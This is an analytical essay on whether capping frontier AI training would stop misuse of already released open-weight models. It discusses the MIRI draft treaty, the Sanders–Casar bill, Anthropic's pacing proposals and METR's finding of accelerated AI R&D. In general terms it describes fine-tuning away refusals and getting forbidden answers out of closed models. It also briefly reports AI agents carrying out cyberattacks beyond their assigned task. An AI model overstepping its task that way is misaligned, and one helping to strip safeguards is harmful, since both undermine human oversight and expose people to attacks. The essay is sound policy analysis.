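# Would restraining frontier AI development still leave misuse of open-weight and older models?

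## What a cap on frontier training restricts and what it leaves alone

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Since 2025, a growing number of researchers, legislators and even company heads have proposed slowing or stopping work on stronger ones. The bluntest proposal is a training cap, a rule that forbids training runs above a set amount of computation. If every country complied, today's models would stay in use and nobody would train a better one. Supporters mostly fear superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks, which its makers might fail to control.

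Misuse is a concern even without superintelligence. A capable enough model might help someone make a biological weapon, break into a power company or defraud thousands of pensioners. Some capable models are already on private hard disks around the world because their developers published them for download, and a cap on new training has no obvious effect on those copies. How much that matters depends first on how developers make a model and what it takes to use one afterwards.

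### Training a model and running one

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, and their report contains the most detailed written proposal for a training cap.

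In pre-training, the developer starts with weights that do nothing useful, feeds the model enormous amounts of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Post-training is any further training after that. The developer might reward the model for solving problems, or fine-tune it on a small set of examples so that it does one job well. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Inference is running the model, when the computer applies the weights to a user's text to produce new text without changing the weights.

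The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training runs are commonly compared using the H100, a specialised AI chip from Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of them, working at half their peak rate, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, which would take the same chips six years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them two centuries. Finishing that run in three months would take about 13,000 H100s, with very fast connections between them because they must keep exchanging updates to the weights.

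Running a model takes far less computation than training it. Producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each weight the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights therefore spends about 2×10^14 FLOP on a thousand-token answer, one five-billionth of a 10^24 FLOP training run. Memory is usually what limits users, because the weights have to fit on the chips. One H100 holds 80 gigabytes. A model with 120 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on one chip. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fits on sixteen.

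A single bad actor running one copy of a model needs very little hardware. A company with millions of customers needs whole data centres for inference, and an attacker who wanted a thousand copies working in parallel would also have to buy or rent a good deal of hardware. A cap on training is feasible, and a cap on use much harder, because it is easier to notice thousands of chips drawing power in one building than one chip under a desk.

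### Who holds the weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Either kind can be sub-frontier, meaning clearly less capable than the best models of its time. Open-weight models can also come close to the frontier, and the open-weight lag is the time it takes one to match the level a closed model has reached.

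Safeguards against misuse also depend on who holds the weights. A closed developer can screen users' prompts and the model's replies, look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, ban accounts, and withdraw a model. All of these require users to reach the model through the developer. Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the only protections left are the exclusion of dangerous material from the training data and the refusals the developer trained into the model, which the new owner can train away.

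Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, and he is largely right about closed models. His claim stops being true of an open-weight model on the day it is released, because its safeguards then depend on whoever holds a copy.

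Closed models can be misused too. Users can still craft inputs that get forbidden answers out of frontier models, which Scher and colleagues call relatively easy. They also note that many companies already monitor for users who try to make biological weapons, but doubt that anyone knows how complete this monitoring is. When a closed model's safeguards fail, its developer can still fix the weakness or cut off the customer, which nobody can do for a model that has been downloaded.

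### The MIRI draft agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is written as a treaty led by the United States and China, with fifteen articles and commentary on each. Its stated purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and its core is a set of limits on the number of operations used in training. According to the commentary, the drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

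| Size of one training run | Rule in the draft | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and approval from US and Chinese inspectors | A week to two years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |

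Training runs in the middle, "monitored" band would need approval as well as monitoring. A developer would have to hand over all its training code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from on-site inspectors. The new international body running the scheme could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24.

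Limits on training compute would have little effect without control of the chips, so the draft requires every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Owners could keep their chips and continue to use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Smaller clusters could stay in private hands. The drafters chose the threshold partly because few individuals own that much hardware and partly because smaller clusters are very hard to find.

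A further article of the draft would have governments prohibit or supervise research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover work on faster AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run across scattered machines. Without these limits, a fixed cap would allow more capable systems each year, because better methods keep reducing the computation that a given level of ability requires. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. States that broke the rules would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres.

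Inference stays legal. The drafters want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and give continued use of current versions of ChatGPT as an example. Inspectors at the monitored sites would check that the chips are running models and not training prohibited ones. They could do this partly by limiting the speed of connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than inference does. They would not usually check what people were asking the models to do.

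Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. In the notes to the agreement's article on training, they write that because many of these will have open weights, "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", though it is feasible to prevent large modifications. The three models they use to illustrate the training ceiling (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B) are all open-weight. The agreement would therefore make it illegal to train those models again, but people could keep using existing copies.

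The limit on modifications looks weaker than the drafters suggest. They chose the sixteen-chip allowance because a cluster that size would need an impractical two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the ceiling for further training of an old model is ten times lower, and the same cluster reaches it in 73 days. Someone who ran the cluster in secret for that long could do as much post-training on a downloaded model as the agreement permits anyone to do, and could then continue past the limit. The first week of training, which stays below 10^22 FLOP, would not even need to be secret. The drafters' two-year estimate assumes that the cluster runs efficiently, so a real project might take longer, and whistleblowers or sales records might expose it. The drafters are mainly concerned here with modifications big enough to move an old model towards superintelligence, and 10^23 FLOP may well be the right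 order of magnitude for those, but training a model to stop refusing takes much less compute.

The draft does address misuse in some ways. The international body could test models from declared training runs for dangerous abilities in particular fields, and inspect their training data for signs that the developer was training for a dangerous task. It would also watch for new prompting methods that get much better results from old models, since these involve no training and so fall under no threshold. Outside the treaty text, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could work with China now on standards for open-weight models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The draft's article on training has no rule on whether a developer may publish the weights of a model it already has.

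All this rests on a judgement about the models of 2025. The drafters say that if someone has already trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, governance has to cover use as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. That judgement concerns AI research and does not settle whether the same models could help a poisoner or a thief. It is also dated. In September 2026 Amodei cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

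### The Sanders–Casar bill and the pacing proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced US legislation on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it later that month. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

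The summary defines its target by ability, whereas the MIRI draft counts operations. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, if people could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion would cover an open-weight model that falls just short when its developer publishes it but that others could easily modify to qualify. A downloaded model that is merely good at writing malicious software falls well below the threshold, and the summary does not mention weights already in circulation.

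Casar went further in the sponsors' statement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, saying the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. It could plausibly order a company to remove them from a model on the company's own servers, but it is hard to see what that order would mean for a model with copies on ten thousand laptops, many of them abroad. The bill is also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

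The companies' own proposals are milder. In June 2026 Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, arguing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Anthropic offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, and said that the leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Many employees of these companies evidently did want a slowdown, since 1,134 of them had signed a public statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" by 28 July, 267 anonymously, according to a copy of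 the list kept by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in what models can do, so that work on preventing risks such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism could keep up. The Indian Express describes his plan in three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to extend the coordination worldwide. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training, so developers would keep producing stronger models, with more time between them for testing. In November he added five elements that he considers the minimum for effective legislation.

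Each of the three steps acts on companies that are training models, and none affects a model that is already outside its developer's control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi finds Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social ones. That is fair for systems that have safeguards, but it leaves out those whose users have removed them.

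Of the pacing camp's policies, its China policy comes closest to addressing open weights. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation (distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier with far less computation than they would otherwise need, and notes that many of the companies doing it release their weights. Stopping this distillation would delay the next strong open model but leave existing ones available.

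### Three kinds of misuse

None of these plans would recall models that are already public, and published files are hard to withdraw, so the useful question is which model a given act of misuse would require.

Some misuse is already possible with released weights, and a cap on training would not prevent it. The risk a released model adds depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools they have, such as a web search. A downloaded model that recites a textbook gives almost no uplift, even if its output looks alarming, while one that corrects a novice's mistakes for weeks might give a lot.

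Other misuse is possible only with closed models that exist today. A cap does not remove these models' capabilities, but it leaves the developer's filters, monitoring and bans in place and gives the developer time to improve them. This protection lasts as long as the weights stay private and nobody builds an open model of equal strength. It could end if someone steals the weights, a rival distills the model or the company changes its policy.

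The remaining misuse would need models that nobody has trained yet. A cap most directly prevents this kind of misuse, and the MIRI draft would delay it for decades if the agreement held. A pacing agreement would delay it less, perhaps by the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain.

Better prompting or a week of fine-tuning may allow misuse with a released model that once required a closed one, without any large training run. This gradual spread of an ability from the few developers who first reach it to everyone else is called capability diffusion, and a cap on the size of new training runs only partly slows it.

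Restraint might block every route to an AI catastrophe or only some of them, and Scher and colleagues would accept blocking only some. They think misuse could cause unprecedented catastrophes that humanity would probably survive, but that it would not survive losing control of a superintelligence. So they consider a halt worthwhile even if it prevents only loss of control, and any reduction in misuse is a bonus. A voter who supports a pause because of Casar's remark about biochemical weapons has been promised protection from misuse. A cap can prevent most of that harm without restricting any released weights if catastrophic misuse requires models that don't exist yet, but it comes too late if a model people can already download is enough.

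## The view that misuse would continue because the weights are already public

The case that a training cap would do little against misuse takes only a few steps:

1. Some models that anyone can download already have abilities that help people do harm.
2. Nobody can undo their release.
3. Whoever holds a copy can remove its safeguards.
4. A training cap restricts only the making of new models.
5. So people will go on using those abilities for harm after the cap takes effect.

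The writers below each argue for part of this, and several of them want restraint anyway.

### The objection in the 2023 pause debate

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk post, held a debate week on pausing AI. In *What's in a Pause?*, David Manheim (2023) argued for a moratorium agreed between countries, but wrote, "Current systems aren't going to be withdrawn." According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, his proposed regulator would work like the US Food and Drug Administration, with a fast track for small models and trivial new uses of old ones. But to show that AI was already an emergency, Manheim pointed to harms that needed no new model, such as election interference, incitement to violence and a proof of concept for designing chemical weapons with AI.

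A commenter called tommcgrath wrote that existing systems might well be dangerous, but that it was confused or misleading to link those dangers to a pause in frontier development, which would do nothing about them. The chemical weapons example involved MegaSyn, a special-purpose model that a pause on large language models would probably not have affected. He also knew of no compelling case of a cutting-edge language model causing the kind of harm a pause was meant to prevent. He valued open-sourcing, thought it was under threat, and worried that people were confusing what current models do with what future ones might do.

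Manheim answered that tracking computing power was necessary for both problems. This reply is weak because tracking could expose a large secret training run but would miss somebody running a downloaded model on one or two chips. Another commenter, Remmelt, claimed that companies could not build frontier models if governments fully enforced the laws against current harms, including copyright and data protection law. Even enforcement that strict would not stop people from running the copies they had already downloaded.

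Manheim had already conceded the narrow point in his own post. He wanted every country to pass a law that would, from 2025, ban any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it, but he wrote that this "isn't helpful for the most obvious immediate risks". For those, he proposed monitoring how people use AI and prosecuting misuse under existing law.

### Why release is permanent

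Publishing a model's weights permanently ends its developer's control over safeguards, access and withdrawal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities therefore creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Releasing a harmless model is also irreversible but doesn't create this risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, also finds that nobody can recall a released model, and that developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release one.

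Amodei accepts the same point. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei did not sign. In a post for Anthropic, he wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk of cyber and biological attacks than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He still opposed a ban on US companies using Chinese open models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Anyone who thinks a training cap is useless against misuse could argue similarly that the cap would bind laboratories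 but not criminals who already have the weights.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, according to Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard's Belfer Center, in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). By contrast, he says, a state-of-the-art effort to train a closed model to refuse disguised requests can take more than a million hours of chip time. Most people who want an unrestricted model can skip the fine-tuning, because Casper counts about 15,000 "uncensored" models already on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

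Open release also removes the developer's evidence of misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic learned people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees, which also let it ban and report the accounts. No company can monitor a model running on someone's own computer in this way. The shortage of known attacks using open weights is therefore weak evidence that none have happened, though it is no evidence that they have.

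### How much harm released models can do

The argument depends most on its first step, and much of the evidence for that step comes from closed models. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, draws on its author's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-east Nigeria. They described using major frontier systems to plan tactics and improve their weapons and security since 2023, a year in which tommcgrath knew of no compelling examples. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. The article also reports that the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

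Those are commercial chatbots, whose developers can still tighten filters and close accounts. A training cap would leave them running, so the cases support the claim that misuse would continue, but they are much weaker evidence about published weights. The researcher also notes that none of the known cases has reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack.

Tech Against Terrorism has built a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI models. In a pilot run, almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful uplift to someone preparing a terrorist act, despite the guardrails, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*. The article concludes that users can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model, so release may be "catastrophically irreversible". Grading a model's answers is a weaker test than measuring whether people get further with the model than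 without it, so the one-third figure is best read as a measure of how readily the models help.

The largest estimate of deaths in the debate comes from a 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The post estimates that if a model with that ability were public, there would be about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if such models stayed closed and had good safeguards.

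Nearly all of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. The writer puts the toll of Covid-19 at around 30 million deaths and guesses that open release would raise the chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". At 0.1%, the expected toll is 30,000 a year. An expected toll of 100,000 requires an added chance of about a third of one percent, or some pandemics much worse than Covid, which the writer allows for. The estimate also depends heavily on how many slightly competent people want to start a pandemic. One commenter said terrorists have plenty of cheap ways to do enormous damage and mostly don't use them. The writer agreed that this reduces the risk substantially, but thought a handful of attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this low. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

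I would not rely on the 100,000 figure as a forecast, and it applies only once a model that can significantly help amateurs has been released. The post does not claim that this had happened. Its writer gave perhaps a 35% chance that o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, could help amateurs that much if someone drew out its full abilities. Open models have improved a great deal since then. In 2026 AISI found that the best of them were four to seven months behind closed models at cyber tasks, but it warned against using those tests to judge other abilities.

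The writer says that publishing such a model would be "paying a large tax in blood", but that people whose main worry is losing control of AI should not campaign against it. Open models help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The writer, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths. For stronger models, such as those that could significantly speed up AI research, the writer thinks the harms outweigh the benefits.

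### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026), Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues imagine that a major attack has happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have led to it. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a major event is one that kills or badly injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Some frontier AI laws use similar thresholds.

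"Something's eventually going to happen," Casper said, and he sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He thinks the model involved will probably be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Only an attack using a well-guarded closed model would clearly count against this prediction. The prediction does emphasize choices that people make after training, or at least apart from the size of the training run. A developer decides whether to filter hazardous biology out of the training data, how hard to train the model to refuse, whether to monitor users and whether to publish the weights. A distributor decides whether to host the uncensored copies that follow. A cap on training runs would not determine any of these choices.

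He is less sure about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks, because there is less open research on them and there has been no major incident so far. He mentions an attack in India in which the perpetrators consulted models about toxic substances such as ricin. But he says nobody knows what these models could do if someone drew out their full abilities.

### What the argument leaves open

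The argument is valid if "harm" means the same thing at the start and at the end. If released models can help someone write scam messages or plan an ambush, then scams and ambushes will continue under a cap. To show that engineered pandemics would also remain possible, one has to establish that a released model gives enough help with one. People discussing "catastrophic misuse" can easily confuse Casper's threshold of 50 casualties with the 30 million deaths in the 2025 post, a number 600,000 times larger. A person can be fairly confident that an AI-assisted attack of the first size is coming and quite unsure about the second.

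The argument also doesn't cover misuse that would require a stronger model than any now public. The 2025 post predicts that deaths will rise with capability, first because amateurs would succeed more often and later because models could help design new pathogens. A cap that held would prevent some of that increase. Amodei himself concludes that controls have to come earlier because nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. He supports chip controls partly because they make it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law, and he wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

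Casper told the Gazette that open models stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open model with the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might appear around Christmas 2026. He suspects that large attacks on infrastructure may not need anything much stronger. The open model he described had not been published when he spoke, and nobody had capped training, so restraint early enough to stop its release would have made a difference. Restraint that came a year later might not have.

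Publicly available AI abilities can also grow without any new training run, if a company publishes a model it has kept closed. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested it by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, open or closed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard keeps shifting, because each release raises the level against which the next developer measures its own model. After a freeze, a company with a strong closed model could use the same test to justify publishing it, and the MIRI draft has no rule to prevent this.

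## The view that a cap would still prevent the worst misuse

Advocates of a training cap, such as the MIRI drafters, accept that people will keep using models they have already downloaded. They and others defend a cap with three independent arguments. Some argue that a cap is meant to stop people losing control to a superhuman AI, and that humanity can survive the misuse of weaker models. Some argue that the deadliest misuse needs models that nobody has trained, and that nobody would train them under a cap. Others argue that a government that acts before a catastrophically dangerous model exists can leave people free to run the models they have.

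### Misuse that humanity would survive

Scher and colleagues think humanity "can probably survive" misuse, as well as other dangers such as economic upheaval, war between states and AI-aided repression. They call a halt "an effective tool" against several of these dangers, but consider it the only acceptable response to an AI that could permanently disempower humanity.

Rough arithmetic shows why they rank the dangers this way. They report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800 million deaths. The 2025 post on open-weight releases gives a guess of 100,000 extra deaths a year from a public model that could help amateurs build weapons. At that rate, it would take 8,000 years to reach 800 million deaths, or 80 years if the guess is a hundred times too low.

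This comparison matters less to the case for a cap than it seems to, because a cap doesn't cause the misuse. Someone with a downloaded model can do the same harm whether or not governments stop new training, unless a stronger model would have helped the defenders. So supporters of a cap need to believe that misuse is survivable only if they argue for working on a cap before anything else, or for leaving existing open-weight models alone.

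"Survive" is also a low bar. Humanity would survive a pandemic that killed one person in ten, but 800 million people would die, as many as the expected toll above. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today should find the two about equally bad. Extinction is much worse for someone who also counts the generations that would never be born. Scher and colleagues state their judgement in one sentence, so a reader who doubts the word "probably" has little to go on.

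People who hold this view would have reason to drop it if they saw credible evidence that a downloadable model could lead to the collapse of civilisation, for example by helping a small group make several pandemic pathogens at once. They would still support a cap, but the evidence would undermine their decision to keep it legal to run existing models. They already say that decision depends on nobody having trained a model that can cause a catastrophe through use alone.

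### The ceiling argument

The 2025 post also predicted that deaths from misuse would rise as models improved. If that is right, and a cap holds worldwide, poisoners in the next decade will get about as much help from models as they do today. The argument is appealing because it doesn't rely on catching anybody or on a company's filters working. A person who strips out a model's refusals gets everything the model can do, but that doesn't include help designing a pathogen if the model never had that ability.

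This argument assumes that the cap is below the level at which models enable mass killing. The misuse of Claude that Anthropic detected suggests that some people already think current models are worth trying for biological weapons work, but it doesn't show that any of them got far. The best open models are also not far behind closed ones like Claude. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, told CBS News that its model trails the top American ones overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is the company's own claim, and it concerns software rather than biology. Still, it would be surprising if open models were close behind in most fields but very weak in the dangerous ones, unless their developers had deliberately kept dangerous material out of the training data.

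The ceiling argument fails for a given kind of mass harm if released weights already contain the ability to cause it, or if someone can draw that ability out with better prompting or further training. The argument might still hold for other kinds. For example, a cap could come too late to stop automated fraud but early enough to stop engineered pandemics.

The ceiling would also rise as training methods improved. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, after a little over four years, a training run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would match a run a hundred times larger today. At the high end, this would take less than 14 months. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their limit will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time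 an agreement takes effect.

Barnett, who also helped to draft that agreement, thinks governments would need some limits on research as well as a cap to hold AI back for more than a few months. He expects these limits to be hard to enforce, because researchers can move to countries that refuse inspection and states may not let rivals inspect their classified programmes.

A good trial of the ceiling argument would compare two similar groups of people without laboratory training. One group would have the best open model, with its refusals removed and experts helping them to prompt it, and the other would have only web search. Both would attempt the difficult steps of weapons work on harmless substitutes. If the first group succeeded far more often, the ceiling would already be too high, and people who rely on the argument ought to change their minds. A small difference would support the argument,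 but only for the model tested and the methods known at the time for getting help out of it.

### The claim that open weights are not the immediate problem

On 24 November 2026, a member of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, posted a short case for stopping frontier development and leaving open weights alone (danielms, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*). The writer discloses at the start that they work at a company that serves open-weight models. A ban on open weights would hurt such a company, and a stop to frontier development would mostly hurt its competitors, which is a reason to check the argument but not to ignore it.

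danielms thinks the biggest current danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until one is too powerful to contain. The writer expects no help from the companies, wants somebody "with a big stick" to threaten them, and points to the Sanders–Casar bill. Banning open models or data centres is unnecessary for this and might backfire. Today's open models aren't intelligent enough, and can't work for long enough, to improve themselves. Smaller laboratories also lack the computing power that AI research takes.

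The point about computing power is a good one, but it is about loss of control and doesn't carry over to misuse, because an attacker with one downloaded model doesn't need to run a research programme. So the post supports aiming a cap at the frontier companies, but does little to show that the models already in circulation are safe.

Scott Alexander reached a similar position in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He is neutral about open weights and sees no need to spend political capital on banning them now, though he doubts they are sustainable in the long run. He says the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open one for several years. If the closed models were under control and an open one turned dangerous, people would have those months to prepare. But he says nobody yet knows how to control the closed models.

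danielms makes a stronger claim about the gap, that the companies' internal models are far ahead of open ones and that the distance is "probably" widening. The evidence offered for the widening is a link to an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training, and interviewed about 15 key staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential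 RSI in 2027*. The main public evidence is an index combining scores from many tests, which has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but says this number is very uncertain.

There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump. Without that jump, he puts the speed-up at about 1.4 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* calls this a fair point about the scores, but also reports AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. The index covers tasks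 that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

The larger problem for the claim about open models is that METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller against other companies' models. METR says this could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. An investigation of one closed company can't show whether the gap with open models is widening, because that depends on how fast the open developers are moving.

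Suppose an open model starts six months behind, and the frontier then moves at twice its old pace for a year. The outcome depends on the open developers' pace:

| Open developers' pace | Gap in ability after a year | Open-weight lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 18 months of progress at the old pace | 9 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 12 months of progress at the old pace | 6 months |
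| Twice as fast | 6 months of progress at the old pace | 3 months |

In the middle row, Alexander and danielms are both right. The lag is still six months, but twice as much progress now happens in six months, so the gap in ability has doubled. In the bottom row, the gap in ability hasn't changed and the lag has halved. METR's figure is consistent with all three rows.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is not widening. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) reports that the average performance gap between open models and the best proprietary ones narrowed sharply over the past year. Raffi Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights, so he has an interest too. His comparison also predates most of the models that matter here. METR saw scores for three internal Anthropic models better than any available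 to the public, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that their training finished between July and October. Open models could be gaining on the models companies sell while falling behind the ones they keep to themselves.

danielms's "probably" therefore seems fair for the gap between internal and open models, at least for now. It may not last. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly because the details risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. He evidently thinks competitors could copy at least some of what Anthropic does.

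A wide gap between frontier and open models also has drawbacks for preventing misuse. If governments stopped only the frontier companies, open developers could keep improving their models until they caught up, and a wider gap would leave more room for improvement. The MIRI draft avoids this by binding everyone. Under either plan, the stronger the unreleased models, the more a thief would gain by stealing them.

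danielms would presumably need evidence that an open model could do long stretches of AI research unaided before seeing open weights as an immediate problem. The post's case would also be weaker if an assessment like METR's found a similar speed-up at an open developer such as Moonshot.

### Acting before a dangerous model exists

Barnett gives the best reason for capping training early. Governments can enforce a rule on training by watching a modest number of large sites, but they can't enforce a rule on use that way. Under the regime he describes, people could keep running existing systems, because he doesn't think these are catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a model that dangerous, governments would also have to monitor inference, down to small clusters, and he thinks that might be prohibitively difficult.

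He says that training such a model is "almost impossible" to reverse, even if its developer never releases it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had done so. Releasing the model would make its training even harder to reverse.

This argument doesn't depend on a disputed death toll, and it explains why a strict rule on training can go with a relaxed rule on use. Its weak point is the assumption that no catastrophically dangerous model exists yet. Barnett defines the term to include models that can directly cause catastrophic harm, models that can substantially help to develop such a model, and models that people could modify to do either. A downloadable model that is harmless as published therefore counts if a week of fine-tuning could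 make it catastrophically dangerous.

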